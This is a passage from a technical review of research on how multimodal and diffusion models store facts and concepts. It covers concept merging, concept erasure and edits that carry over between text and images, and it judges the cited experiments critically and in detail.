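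Textual Inversion, a competing method, learns only a vector for the new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged, yet it scored highest for likeness (0.827). This was partly because it copied the photographs too closely, and its images followed the prompt less well (0.670). Even so, the unchanged network could evidently produce much of the concept's appearance when given a suitable input.

### Merging two concepts

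Kumari and colleagues combine concepts in two ways. In joint training, the model learns from both sets of photographs at once, with a separate new token for each. The other way starts from models that have each learned one concept and computes merged matrices directly:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|WC_{\text{reg}}^T - W_0C_{\text{reg}}^T\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad WC^T = V$$

The rows of $C$ are the text vectors for the words in the new concepts' captions, and $V$ holds the outputs that the separately trained matrices give for them. $C_{\text{reg}}$ contains vectors from about 1,000 random captions, for which the merged matrix should behave like the original $W_0$. This is ROME's problem with many keys instead of one, and Lagrange multipliers again give the solution:

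$$\hat{W} = W_0 + (V - W_0C^T)(DC^T)^{-1}D, \qquad D = C(C_{\text{reg}}^TC_{\text{reg}})^{-1}$$

The calculation takes about two seconds. For a small example, let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, and let the words for two new concepts have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. One trained model turns the first into $(2,0)$, and another turns the second into $(1,3)$. The merged matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

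The edited matrix gives both outputs exactly, but the concepts share part of it, because the second concept's output uses the first column, which also produces the first concept's output. The edit also affects a third word with the vector $(0,1)$, which now gives $(-1,3)$ instead of $(0,1)$. Real text vectors have many more dimensions, which makes it easier to keep other words' outputs unchanged.

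### Which combinations survive

The researchers tested five pairs of concepts, including a cat with a chair and a dog with a moongate. They compared Custom Diffusion with Textual Inversion and with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole image network. Both scores are CLIP similarities.

| Method | Match to the prompt | Likeness to the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.544 | 0.630 |
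| DreamBooth | 0.783 | 0.695 |
| Custom Diffusion, all UNet weights | 0.787 | 0.691 |
| Custom Diffusion, one concept after the other | 0.797 | 0.700 |
| Custom Diffusion, closed-form merge | 0.800 | 0.695 |
| Custom Diffusion, joint training | 0.801 | 0.706 |

Likeness was 0.775 for single concepts and at most 0.706 for pairs. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a picture of a cat on a chair resembles a photograph of the cat less than a picture of the cat alone does. The averages can also fail to show that a concept was lost. Training on one concept after the other scored almost as well as joint training, although the researchers saw the model forget the first concept.

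The generated images also show failures in combining concepts. When combining a cat and a wooden pot, DreamBooth left out the cat in three of the four images shown. On a larger set of 101 pairs, the closed-form merge sometimes failed to preserve an object's appearance, as with one sofa. Custom Diffusion struggled to put a pet cat and a pet dog in one scene, or a teddy bear next to a toy tortoise. Combining three new concepts worked only for some sets of concepts.

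Even before learning any new concepts, the original model struggled to draw a cat and a dog together, so these failures don't necessarily mean the new concepts overwrote each other. In both models, the attention maps for "cat" and "dog" largely overlapped, so both words were influencing the same parts of the image. Kumari and colleagues suggest that their model inherited this weakness from the original.

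### What later merging methods changed

Some later methods still focus on the key and value matrices. *Textual Localization* (2024) compared training different sets of cross-attention matrices, and training only the keys and values gave the best scores for images with several concepts. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* applies ROME-style rank-one edits to learned visual concepts.

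Other methods try to limit interference between words. According to *AlignIT* (2024), existing methods also alter the keys and values of words other than the new concept, as expected when every word passes through the same matrices. For a prompt that describes the user's cat "dancing in front of times square", AlignIT takes only the cat's keys and values from the customised model and takes those for the quoted words from the original. The need for this correction is evidence against the idea that each learned concept is stored separately.

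*MC²* (2024) deals with the overlapping attention maps. It keeps a separately trained module for each concept and adjusts the attention weights at every denoising step so that the concepts occupy different parts of the image. The same adjustment can be used without customised modules, which supports the view that some combinations fail because of layout rather than storage.

*FreeCustom* (2024) combines several concepts without any training. It uses self-attention to bring in features from other images during generation, so a user's particular dog and hat can appear together in the result even though the model's weights don't store either one.

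### What a successful merge shows about storage

If a model can draw two learned concepts together, the changes that taught them are compatible, but the model does not necessarily store the concepts separately. The closed-form merge has a solution whenever the text vectors involved are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This depends on how the text encoder represents the words. Two concepts can meet the condition and still share every weight that the merge changes, as well as the rest of the UNet.

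The separate modules in MC² are no better as evidence, because the experimenter separated them by training them apart. To test for separate stores, researchers could train a model on both concepts together and look for a double dissociation. They would also have to check that the model could still draw ordinary dogs and cats, to avoid mistaking damage to a general ability for the loss of a particular pet.

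### When an erased concept comes back

Concept removal is similarly hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues note that weak closed-form edits leave traces of a concept, while strong ones degrade the images. A model may still be able to generate a concept that ordinary prompts no longer produce. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that concepts reported as erased can reappear under other conditions, and that a method can look thorough on one test but fail another.

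An erasure method might steer the model away from a concept when a prompt asks for it, or it might reduce the model's ability to draw the concept at all. On the standard test, both produce an image without the concept. If the concept later reappears without retraining, and the test that recovers it didn't supply the missing information, the weights must still have held the concept, and the edit had blocked only one way of reaching it. This is clearly the case for Diff-QuickFix, which never changes the UNet.

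The methods that resisted recovery best in these tests also tended to damage unrelated concepts more. Concepts may share weights, so that removing one thoroughly harms the others, or the methods may change more than they need to. A model trained from the start without the concept would help separate these explanations, because it would show how well a model can draw everything else without that knowledge.

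## The same fact reached through a picture and through a name

A question about the Space Needle can name the tower or show a photograph of it. Vision-language models can answer both versions, so researchers can test how these models store facts in a way that text alone doesn't allow. They edit a fact using one kind of input and then ask about it using the other. If both questions draw on the same stored fact, the edit should change both answers.

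### How a picture enters a language model

Most of the models in these experiments have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a connector converts these into visual tokens, which have the same form as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 visual tokens. *MMKE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for editing such models, describes LLaVA-1.5's connector as a small MLP and BLIP-2's as a small transformer called a Q-Former. "Native" models such as Gemma 3 differ in being trained on images and text together from the start.

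Questions about photographs usually use a phrase like "this building" instead of a name. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention between image and text, and found that visual information joins the question's words in two stages in the lower to middle layers, first broadly and then more selectively. The model may therefore recognise the building only after some of the layers that recall facts from a name have already run. If so, a question about a picture is a two-hop question with the name as its bridge entity.

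### Two ways of tracing that disagree

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, began with ordinary causal tracing in LLaVA. They added noise to the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, but even restoring ten layers at a time did not bring the answer back. They then changed the question instead of adding noise. In the clean run, the model received a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, it received the same photograph, but "Taj Mahal" replaced "this building", so the question no longer depended on the picture. They then restored activity from the clean run, as in ordinary causal tracing.

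In LLaVA 7B, MLP layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect. Layers 4 to 7 had the largest effect in a text-only model with the same architecture, which received the names. Restoring one layer was enough in LLaVA, while the text-only model needed five restored together. Basu, Grayson and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers and use less of their stored memory to do so.

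*Too Late to Recall* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by adding noise to the visual tokens and leaving the question unchanged. It uses gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer's clean activity would help. In text-only models, early layers at the name and middle to late layers at the end of the question both mattered. In three LLaVA-type models that received pictures, only the later site mattered. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used both sites, whether they received a name or a picture.

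The two results are compatible if the early layers in LLaVA process the words "this building" and do not recall the fact. Basu, Grayson and colleagues use the same photograph in both runs, so restoring an early layer may only undo the change of wording and direct the model back to the picture. The model could then recall the fact in a later layer. In the text-only model, the same kind of swap changes the name itself, so the two traces are not directly comparable.

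Basu, Grayson and colleagues also edited LLaVA at layer 2, with an optimised target value and the closed-form update that Diff-QuickFix uses. On about 450 questions the model had answered wrongly, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and reached 0.76 on paraphrases. Edits to middle and late layers worked less well but still had a clear effect, as in text-only models. The paraphrases reworded questions about the picture, so they don't show whether the edit also changes the answer to a question that gives the name instead of the picture.

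### Recognising the subject too late

*Too Late to Recall* compared recall by picture and by name. It first asked each vision-language model to identify the subject of a picture, and kept only the pictures the model identified correctly. It then asked the model a factual question about the pictured subject, and asked the language model it was built from the same question using the subject's name. Of 14 vision-language models, 11 did worse with the picture than their language models did with the name. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of them, with and without written reasoning.

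| Model | Name | Picture | Name, written steps | Picture, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Writing out the steps usually helped more with pictures than with names. This fits the timing explanation, as it did for two-hop questions in text. Probes gave similar evidence. In the LLaVA-type models, they reliably identified the pictured subject only from the middle to late layers, but in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL they worked well in every layer.

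The researchers also tried to repair the failures. For each of the three LLaVA-type models, they took 100 questions that the model got wrong but its original language model got right. They then copied the language model's early MLP outputs at the name into the run with the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they put the outputs at a random position and 13% when they used back-patching.

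Part of this advantage may come from the choice of position, which was the one where the copied outputs seemed most likely to produce the language model's answer. Those outputs may also already contain the fact, so the repair shows that the later layers can use what the early layers normally supply, but not that the vision-language model could have looked up the fact itself. A stricter test would copy in the hidden state that enters the early MLP layers and compute everything after it with the model's own weights.

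### Layers that are sensitive to words or to pictures

In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to the hidden states of either the text tokens or the visual tokens, one layer of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. Noise in the text tokens affected the output most at different layers than noise in the visual tokens did, and the effect of disturbing both together was not simply the sum of the separate effects. They concluded that an editing method should treat text and images separately, each at its own key layers.

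Noise at a layer damages everything that passes through it, including information that the layer didn't supply, so a layer can be sensitive to noise without storing anything. Edits worked about equally well at layers 16 to 19. Success ranged from 97.7% to 97.8% for edits to the words' hidden states, and from 95.8% to 96.1% for edits to those of the visual tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues chose layer 16 for words and layer 19 for pictures. Their method inserts a trained module at each of these layers and switches both on when a question resembles the edited one, so its success provides little evidence about what the model's original weights store.

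Edits to the visual tokens scored 100% for leaving text-only answers unchanged, which was inevitable because a text-only question contains no visual tokens. For the same reason, such an edit cannot change the answer to a question that only names the subject, however well it works with a picture.

### Different neurons for words and pictures

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, looked for the neurons behind each kind of question. They adapted MMKE-Bench so that each fact has three triggers:

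- The text-only trigger names the subject and includes no picture, as in "What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit?"
- The image trigger shows the rabbit and asks about "the rabbit in the photo".
- The combined trigger shows the rabbit and also names it.

They then scored every MLP neuron in the language model by how strongly it directly favours the answer at the last token of the prompt:

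$$s_i = a_i\,(u \cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activity, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $u$ is the row of the output matrix for the answer word. If a neuron's activity is 3 and the dot product of $v_i$ and $u$ is 0.2, its score is 0.6.

In InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former, the highest-scoring neurons for the image and combined triggers were largely the same, with an overlap of about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between the image and text-only triggers was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The text-only neurons were mostly in deep layers, and the image and combined neurons were mostly in shallower ones. The overlap between the image and text-only triggers was about 0.3 in Qwen-VL and also low in LLaVA, but in both models the neurons for all three triggers were in deep layers.

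Fu, Wang and colleagues infer that the model stores its knowledge of a subject in separate pathways for words and pictures. An edit made with a picture would then miss the neurons that a text-only question uses, and the model would still give the old answer, which they call editing decoupling failure.

Their remedy, DECODE, selects the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each trigger in InstructBLIP, or 40 in the other two models. It adds a learned vector to each neuron's value. It trains the vectors for one set of neurons with text-only questions and those for the other set with pictures. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models answered with the new fact after editing with DECODE or with FiNE, an earlier method that also edits selected neurons.

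| Model | FiNE, text only | FiNE, with picture | DECODE, text only | DECODE, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.3 | 86.5 | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 79.8 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 97.6 |

The failure is substantial in InstructBLIP and small in LLaVA, where DECODE slightly improves text-only answers and makes answers about pictures worse. The failure did not occur with ordinary fine-tuning, which succeeded on at least 98% of questions of each kind in every model. But fine-tuning also changed many unrelated answers, so some of that success may come from a general tendency to give the new answer.

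DECODE did better on average than editing only the neurons for the combined trigger or editing both sets of neurons together. This somewhat supports its choice of neurons, but the comparisons didn't include random sets of neurons.

### Separate stores or separate routes

Finding different high-scoring neurons for the picture and the name doesn't show that the model stores the fact twice, because the score measures only direct effects at the last token. Suppose an early layer retrieves the rabbit's country of origin and attention carries it to the end of the question. The score would not count the early neurons' contribution, and the high-scoring neurons might only help turn the retrieved fact into a word. The picture and the name could therefore share an early store and still lead to different high-scoring neurons.

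Some of the selected neurons don't seem related to the fact. For the question about the Angora rabbit, a high-scoring text-only neuron in InstructBLIP favours names of countries, while the corresponding neuron for the image and combined triggers favours "golf", "hole" and "course". In another case, where the edit should have changed the model's knowledge of the common yellowthroat, a New World warbler, the selected neuron favoured words that begin like "warbler", such as "war" and "Ward". These are only two examples, but they suggest checking, as a control, whether pictures of unrelated subjects activate much the same neurons. If they do, the overlap of 0.93 may reflect a general response to pictures rather than knowledge of the rabbit.

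Fu, Wang and colleagues' own results also count against fully separate stores. DECODE edits one set of neurons at a time, so its intermediate results show how much each edit also affects answers to the other kind of question.

| Model | Neurons edited so far | Text-only questions (%) | Questions with picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Image | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7 | 60.7 |
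| LLaVA-1.5 | Image | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text | 65.9 | 25.8 |

InstructBLIP has almost no overlap between its text and image neurons, yet editing only the image neurons, using pictures, changed nearly 87% of its text-only answers. If the two sets held separate copies of the fact, those answers should mostly have stayed the same. Some of the transfer may be indiscriminate, because the edited model's answers to unrelated questions were only about 46% similar to its original answers.

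To decide between stores and routes, researchers could look for a double dissociation in an unedited model. They would suppress the MLP contributions that matter for a fact when the question names its subject, then check whether the model can still answer from a picture. They would also run the reverse test, suppressing the contributions that matter for the picture and asking by name. In both cases, they would have to check that the model still recognises the subject and that equally large changes at other sites don't have the same effect.

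A model with two routes to one store could also pass this test, if the suppressed parts belong to the routes. A second experiment would edit the fact using only text, then ask about it with a picture while copying in, below the edited layer, the hidden state that normally forms at the name. If the new answer appeared, the model could reach the edited fact when given the right input, so the failure would lie in the route. If the old answer persisted, the model would probably be retrieving the fact from somewhere else when shown the picture.

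### Editing what a picture shows and a fact about it

In other experiments, researchers make two edits and ask a question that requires both. *MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCKEB, a benchmark with 1,278 such pairs for testing. In one pair, a visual edit makes the model identify an image from *Ratatouille* as *Finding Nemo*. A text edit then changes the distributor of *Finding Nemo* from Walt Disney Studios to Warner Bros. The combined question is "Which company distributed the movie shown in the picture?"

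The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 in per cent. The first three columns of scores come from tests run immediately after the edits, and the last column comes from tests run after a gap of 100 edits.

| Method | Visual edit recalled | Text edit recalled | Combined question | Combined question, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.6 | 99.9 | 78.4 | 49.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 99.3 | 99.9 | 80.1 | 53.4 |
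| WISE | 81.2 | 97.7 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| MemEIC | 99.7 | 99.9 | 85.2 | 77.4 |

Recalling both edits was evidently not enough for a model to combine them. The gap between recalling and combining was larger in MiniGPT-4, where fine-tuning one layer gave nearly perfect recall of each edit but only 47.4% on the combined questions.

The successes are also hard to interpret, because the correct answer, "Warner Bros.", is what the text edit trained the model to produce. The fine-tuned layer is at or next to the top of the language model's 32 layers, so almost no layers remain for identifying the film and then looking up its distributor. A success rate of 78% there suggests that the model often connects the wording of the question directly to "Warner Bros.", whatever the picture shows.

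In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that similar questions produced similar activity in a single language layer of InstructBLIP, even when the pictures differed. An edit that relies on this activity could also affect questions about other pictures. One could test this by showing the model a different film and asking the same question.

Seong, Park and colleagues' own method, also called MemEIC, stores visual and text edits in separate small sets of trainable weights (LoRA adapters) in the MLP layers. A further set in the attention layers, called the connector, is active only when a question needs both kinds of edit. MemEIC also saves the edits in an external memory, retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt.

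Keeping two pieces of knowledge in different weights can make them easier to change independently but harder to use together. Without retrieval, separate adapters answered 70.1% of combined questions correctly immediately after the edits, while one shared adapter answered 77.5%. But when the researchers compared adapters with the same total size, separate ones preserved 80.9% of unrelated text answers after visual edits, while a shared one preserved 63.2%.

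The connector made up for this. With a retriever that always found both edits, adding the connector raised the success rate of separate adapters from 78.2% to 99.2%. Retrieval alone, with no change to the weights, gave 64.9%. The prompt contained both new facts in all three cases, so the 99.2% measures how well the model combines supplied facts with its edited weights, not whether it could combine the facts from its weights alone. The training also included combined questions, which may have taught the connector how to answer such questions in general.

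### Learning to recognise a nadaswaram

Most of the edits described so far replace true facts with false ones. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead used edits to fill real gaps in models' knowledge. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts, including the nadaswaram, a wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell.

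Before any edits, models could describe many concepts that they failed to recognise in pictures. Given the names of concepts, Gemma 3 27B wrote a correct short description for 82.8% of them, but it scored 43.1% on recognising them in pictures. On factual questions, it scored 52.2% with the name and 33.7% with a picture. GPT-5.2 had a larger gap on these questions, scoring 67.7% with the name and 40.2% with a picture.

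Across the models, the correlation between describing a concept and recognising it was only 0.16 to 0.37. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues take this to mean that textual and visual knowledge are largely decoupled. But a model could keep all its facts about the nadaswaram in one place and still lack a link from the instrument's appearance to its name. We would expect a weak correlation in that case too.

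They then edited three models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on the roughly 800 to 870 concepts that each had failed to recognise. The edits supplied only the link from a picture to a name. Every method corrected at least 84% of the errors, and most corrected nearly all of them. The researchers followed this with two tests of whether the new link connects to other knowledge:

- In the text test, the model has to describe visible features, such as the shape of the instrument's bell, from the name alone.
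- In the image test, it sees the picture used for the edit and has to answer a factual question, such as where people play "this wind instrument" at weddings.

Scores on both tests ranged from 7% to 28%. In a sample of answers compared before and after editing, most did not change, and the edits corrected about as many as they damaged.

One method provides a baseline for the text test because it fine-tunes only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, which can't affect the answer to a question without a picture. Its scores of 15.7%, 21.3% and 22.0% must therefore be those of the unedited models. No method that changes the language model's weights scored higher. Only putting examples in the prompt did, by 0.1 points in one model.

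The edit trains the model to produce "nadaswaram" from a picture, whereas the text test gives it the word and asks about the picture's content. Edits to ordinary facts often fail in reverse too, so failing the text test doesn't show that the model keeps separate visual and textual stores.

The image test is closer to a two-hop question. Its realistic ceiling is well below 100%, because models don't know all the facts even when given the name. Across all the concepts, Gemma 3 12B scored 43.1% on factual questions that named the concept. After the edits, its image scores ranged from 7.6% to 20.7%, or 28.1% with examples in the prompt.

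Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the timing problem may be responsible, because most of the methods edit the second half of the language model, where the name may become available too late for recall. Fine-tuning the connector should avoid this, since the connector acts before the first language layer. It corrected recognition in about 99% of cases, but raised image scores by only 2 to 5 points compared with fine-tuning the last layer, so an early edit is not enough. The connector is trained only to make the model output "nadaswaram", and the visual tokens that achieve this may still not resemble the hidden state that forms when the model processes the word.

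## Whether an edit made in text shows up in generated images

Unified multimodal models generate both text and images, so researchers can use them to test whether one network relies on the same stored fact for both. Suppose an edit makes such a model complete "The color of the apple is" with "blue". If the model also uses that fact to generate images, it should now draw a blue apple when the prompt asks only for an apple.

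If the apple in the generated image is still red, at least three explanations are possible. The model may have separate stores for text and images, and the edit changed only one of them. It may have a single store with a weak connection to the part that generates the image. Or the edit may reach the image generator but be too weak to override its strong tendency to draw apples in their usual colors, since the apples in the training images were hardly ever blue.

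### How much a unified model shares

Models called "unified" differ in design. *UmniBench* (2025) notes that most current ones keep understanding and generation in distinct sets of weights. In loosely coupled models, information flows mainly from the language model to the image generator. In tightly coupled ones such as BAGEL, each ability has its own weights, but the tokens for both interact through attention. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), later designs increasingly use separate visual pathways, because understanding depends more on meaning and generation needs more visual detail. If an edit made in text doesn't show up in the images one of these models generates, that doesn't show that the edit would also fail to carry over in a network with fully shared weights.

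### Editing the words and checking the picture

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UniKE, a benchmark with 2,971 edited subjects. Of these, 964 have an edited visible attribute (colour, material, shape, size or pattern), and the other 2,007 have an edited relation that a picture can show, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. Most attribute edits come with several image prompts, for a total of 5,535 test cases. The prompts name the subject but reveal neither the old answer nor the new one, so if an apple's colour was edited to blue, a blue apple in the image has to come from the edit.

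The researchers tested three models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. In each, a language model processes the prompt and a diffusion transformer generates the image from its output. They applied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET to five MLP layers of the language model and left the image generator's weights unchanged. An edit succeeds in text if the most probable next token begins the new answer. For images, a large vision-language model checks whether the picture satisfies a statement such as "The apple in this image must be blue".

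The table shows the results as percentages. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the edited model writes what it recalls about the subject before generating an image.

| Model | Editor | New fact in text | New fact in image | New fact in written recall | New fact in image after recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8 | 8.7 | 43.6 | 24.4 |
| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
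| Ovis-U1 | AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 7.4 | 44.5 | 20.7 |
| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9 | 15.2 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | AlphaEdit | 77.9 | 16.1 | 61.7 | 17.3 |
| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.2 |
| OmniGen2 | PMET | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

The best overall image score without written recall was 18.5%. The highest text success rate, about 92%, was for relation edits in OmniGen2, which scored 13% in images. Edits to attributes, such as the apple's colour, worked in text only 34 to 55% of the time, so some images lacked a blue apple because the edit had already failed in text.

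These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Gao and colleagues report no image scores for the unedited models, and some pictures may match the new fact by chance. They also don't report how well the models draw the new fact when the prompt states it outright, as in "a blue apple". An image generator that can't draw a cube-shaped watermelon on request will also fail to draw one after an edit.

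The automated judge adds uncertainty, because the researchers report no comparison with human raters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, found that their judge, a different model, agreed with people on 92% of 200 samples. An 8% error rate matters little for a score of 70%, but it could turn a true score of 10% into anything from 2% to 18%. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between text and images in UniKE, but they could account for small differences between editors.

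### Stating the fact before drawing

Written recall raised the image score for every combination of model and editor. The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, for Ovis-U1 with PMET. In BLIP3o-4B the gains were about one point.

The gains show that the model sometimes failed because it didn't use the edited fact, since it could draw the fact once it was in the text. They don't show that the model stores the facts it uses for writing and drawing in the same place, because a chatbot that writes a prompt for a separate image generator would benefit in the same way.

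After PMET edits, OmniGen2 wrote the new fact in 52% of cases, but only 16% of its images showed it. So in at least 36% of cases, the image generator had text containing the new answer and still didn't draw it. A missing fact can't explain those failures. The generator may have drawn what it usually draws, or it may have been unable to draw what the text described.

Some facts are also hard to show in an image. Occupation was the easiest relation to draw, probably because uniforms and tools are distinctive. Edits that changed who created something were among the hardest, since a photograph of a product rarely shows who designed it. Among attributes, size was the easiest and shape the hardest.

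### From a lone apple to apple juice

UniKE tests attribute edits in up to four stages. For the apple, they might look like this:

1. The prompt asks for the apple alone, against a plain background (959 cases across the benchmark).
2. The apple appears in a realistic setting, such as an orchard (874 cases).
3. It is one of several things in a busy scene, such as a market stall, and the model has to give the new colour to the right object (858 cases).
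4. The prompt asks for something made from the apple, such as juice, which should inherit the colour (837 cases).

Gao and colleagues report results by stage only for the test with written recall. Averaged across models, text success fell by roughly 70% from stage 1 to stage 2, changed little at stage 3 and fell again at stage 4. The text prompts change along with the scene, so "The color of the apple is" becomes something like "The color of the apple in the orchard is". Adding a few words evidently made most of the edits fail in text. The models' written recall of the new fact fell much less, by about a tenth at stage 2 and a quarter by stage 4. The image score fell by 35 to 40% from stage 1 to the later stages.

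Part of this decline may come from how the researchers calculated it. They divided the results at every stage by the number of stage 1 cases, but stage 2 has 9% fewer cases, which could account for nearly all of the loss in written recall there. Stage 4 also assumes that a blue apple should produce blue juice. Juice from a red apple isn't red, so a model that shows the blue apple's juice in an ordinary color has not clearly made a mistake.

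The composition results therefore provide little evidence about whether models store facts separately for text and images. Most of the loss in text occurs when the wording changes, before scenes become complex. Narrow edits in language models have the same weakness.

### The path from the text to the image generator

The three models connect their language model to their image generator differently. Ovis-U1 joins the vectors from the last two language layers, giving 4,096 numbers per token, and a fixed matrix reduces these to 1,536. BLIP3o-4B adds 64 learned query tokens after the prompt and passes on only their hidden states. OmniGen2 passes on the final hidden states of all the text tokens.

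To see how much of an edit gets through, Gao and colleagues gave the edited and unedited models the same neutral image prompts for 100 PMET edits. They measured the relative change in the language model's output,

$$r = \frac{\|C_{\text{edited}} - C_{\text{original}}\|}{\|C_{\text{original}}\|}$$

where $C$ holds the output vectors for the prompt. They also averaged the vectors that reach the image generator and calculated one minus the cosine of the angle between the averages, so that 0 means no change in direction.

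| Model | Relative change $r$ from the edit | Change in direction, edit only | Change in direction, edit and written recall | Gain in image score from recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.154 | 18.6 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 4.6 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.527 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.8 |

This pattern fits a weak connection. BLIP3o-4B, whose output changes most after an edit, also draws the new fact most often without written recall. Written recall helps most in Ovis-U1, where it changes the signal most. But there are only three models. The measurements also show only how far the signal moves, not whether it moves towards "blue", and any added text would move it. A useful control would add a passage of the same length that gives the apple its old colour.

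The researchers suspect that the fixed matrix in Ovis-U1 is a bottleneck because it keeps only about 35% of the edit's squared length. However, it would keep about 37.5% of a random vector's squared length (1,536 of 4,096 dimensions), so it shrinks edits only slightly more than other vectors. The edit seems to be small already before it reaches the matrix, since it makes up about 8% of the signal both before and after, although the before and after figures may come from different editors.

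One possible reason is that the image prompt doesn't mention colour. The text prompt "The color of the apple is" leads attention to pick out the apple's colour. Given only "a photo of an apple", the image generator would have to find the new colour itself among everything else the language model has retrieved about apples.

### Characters with no familiar appearance

If visual habits were the main obstacle, models should do well with subjects they have never seen. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained the language side of four models on profiles of invented characters. One character, Kaelorix, is a blond boy whose favourite fruit is strawberries. They then asked the models for pictures of the characters or of things such as Kaelorix's favourite fruit. To limit bias, their judge captioned each image and then compared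 only the caption with the correct answer.

The models succeeded in 4 to 16% of cases, about as rarely as in UniKE. They had no familiar picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit to compete with the new fact, so a fact learned from text can fail to appear in generated images even when no earlier association interferes.

When BAGEL reasoned in writing first, its overall score rose from 6% to 44%. The score rose from 10% to 63% on prompts that gave the name and required an attribute, but only from 0% to 15% on prompts that gave attributes and required the character. The task resembles a two-hop question, since the model has to arrive at "strawberries" without writing it and then use that result to draw the image.

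BLIP3o did best without written reasoning here, as it did in UniKE. When Niu and colleagues read out the hidden states of its query tokens for the Kaelorix prompt, words about the character were prominent in the middle queries and words for strawberries in the later ones. The queries may give the model extra steps to retrieve a fact before it starts drawing.

### Where a new concept has to enter

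In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly. They taught BAGEL names for 56 unfamiliar 3D objects in one direction only, either from picture to name or from name to picture, and then tested the other direction. Another network checked each generated image by matching it against 24 candidate objects.

After BAGEL learned to name the objects, it drew the right one 36% of the time, compared with 4% before training and 65% after training on drawing itself. After it learned to draw them, it chose the right name from four options 52% of the time, compared with 24% before, but without options it named them no better than the original model. Some knowledge therefore transfers in both directions, which rules out completely separate stores in BAGEL, at least for new concepts.

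How well BAGEL drew the objects also depended on which weights were trained. In each layer, BAGEL uses one set of weights for both understanding and generation, and a second set for generation only. When the researchers trained only the shared MLP weights to name the objects, BAGEL drew 34% of them correctly, compared with 8% when they trained only the shared attention weights. It named the objects almost perfectly in both cases.

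They then froze all the weights and turned the hidden state at an object's name towards the state that forms when BAGEL processes an image of the object. Doing this at layer 7 of 28 produced the right drawing 58% of the time, but from layer 14 onwards it had no effect. Training weights to produce the same match worked best at layers 10 to 14, where about 80% of the drawings were correct. The concept has to be in the hidden state early enough for the remaining layers to use it, much as in two-hop questions.

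Depth alone probably doesn't explain UniKE's results, since its edits were in layers 4 to 10. The form of the edit may matter more. MEMIT and related methods find an output that makes the model produce the word "blue", whereas the successful intervention in BAGEL made a name's hidden state resemble that of a picture. Shi's training of bridge entities in language models towards a state that merely produces the right word didn't help with two-hop questions either.

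A model that shares more weights between tasks doesn't necessarily transfer more between them. Janus-Pro uses 87% of the weights in its main network for both tasks and BAGEL only 50%, yet BAGEL transferred more in both directions. In two other models, the intervention failed at every depth when it used states from pictures but worked with states from ordinary words. Both models encode pictures in a format built for reconstructing them, which may contain little information about what the pictures show.

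### Training one ability at a time

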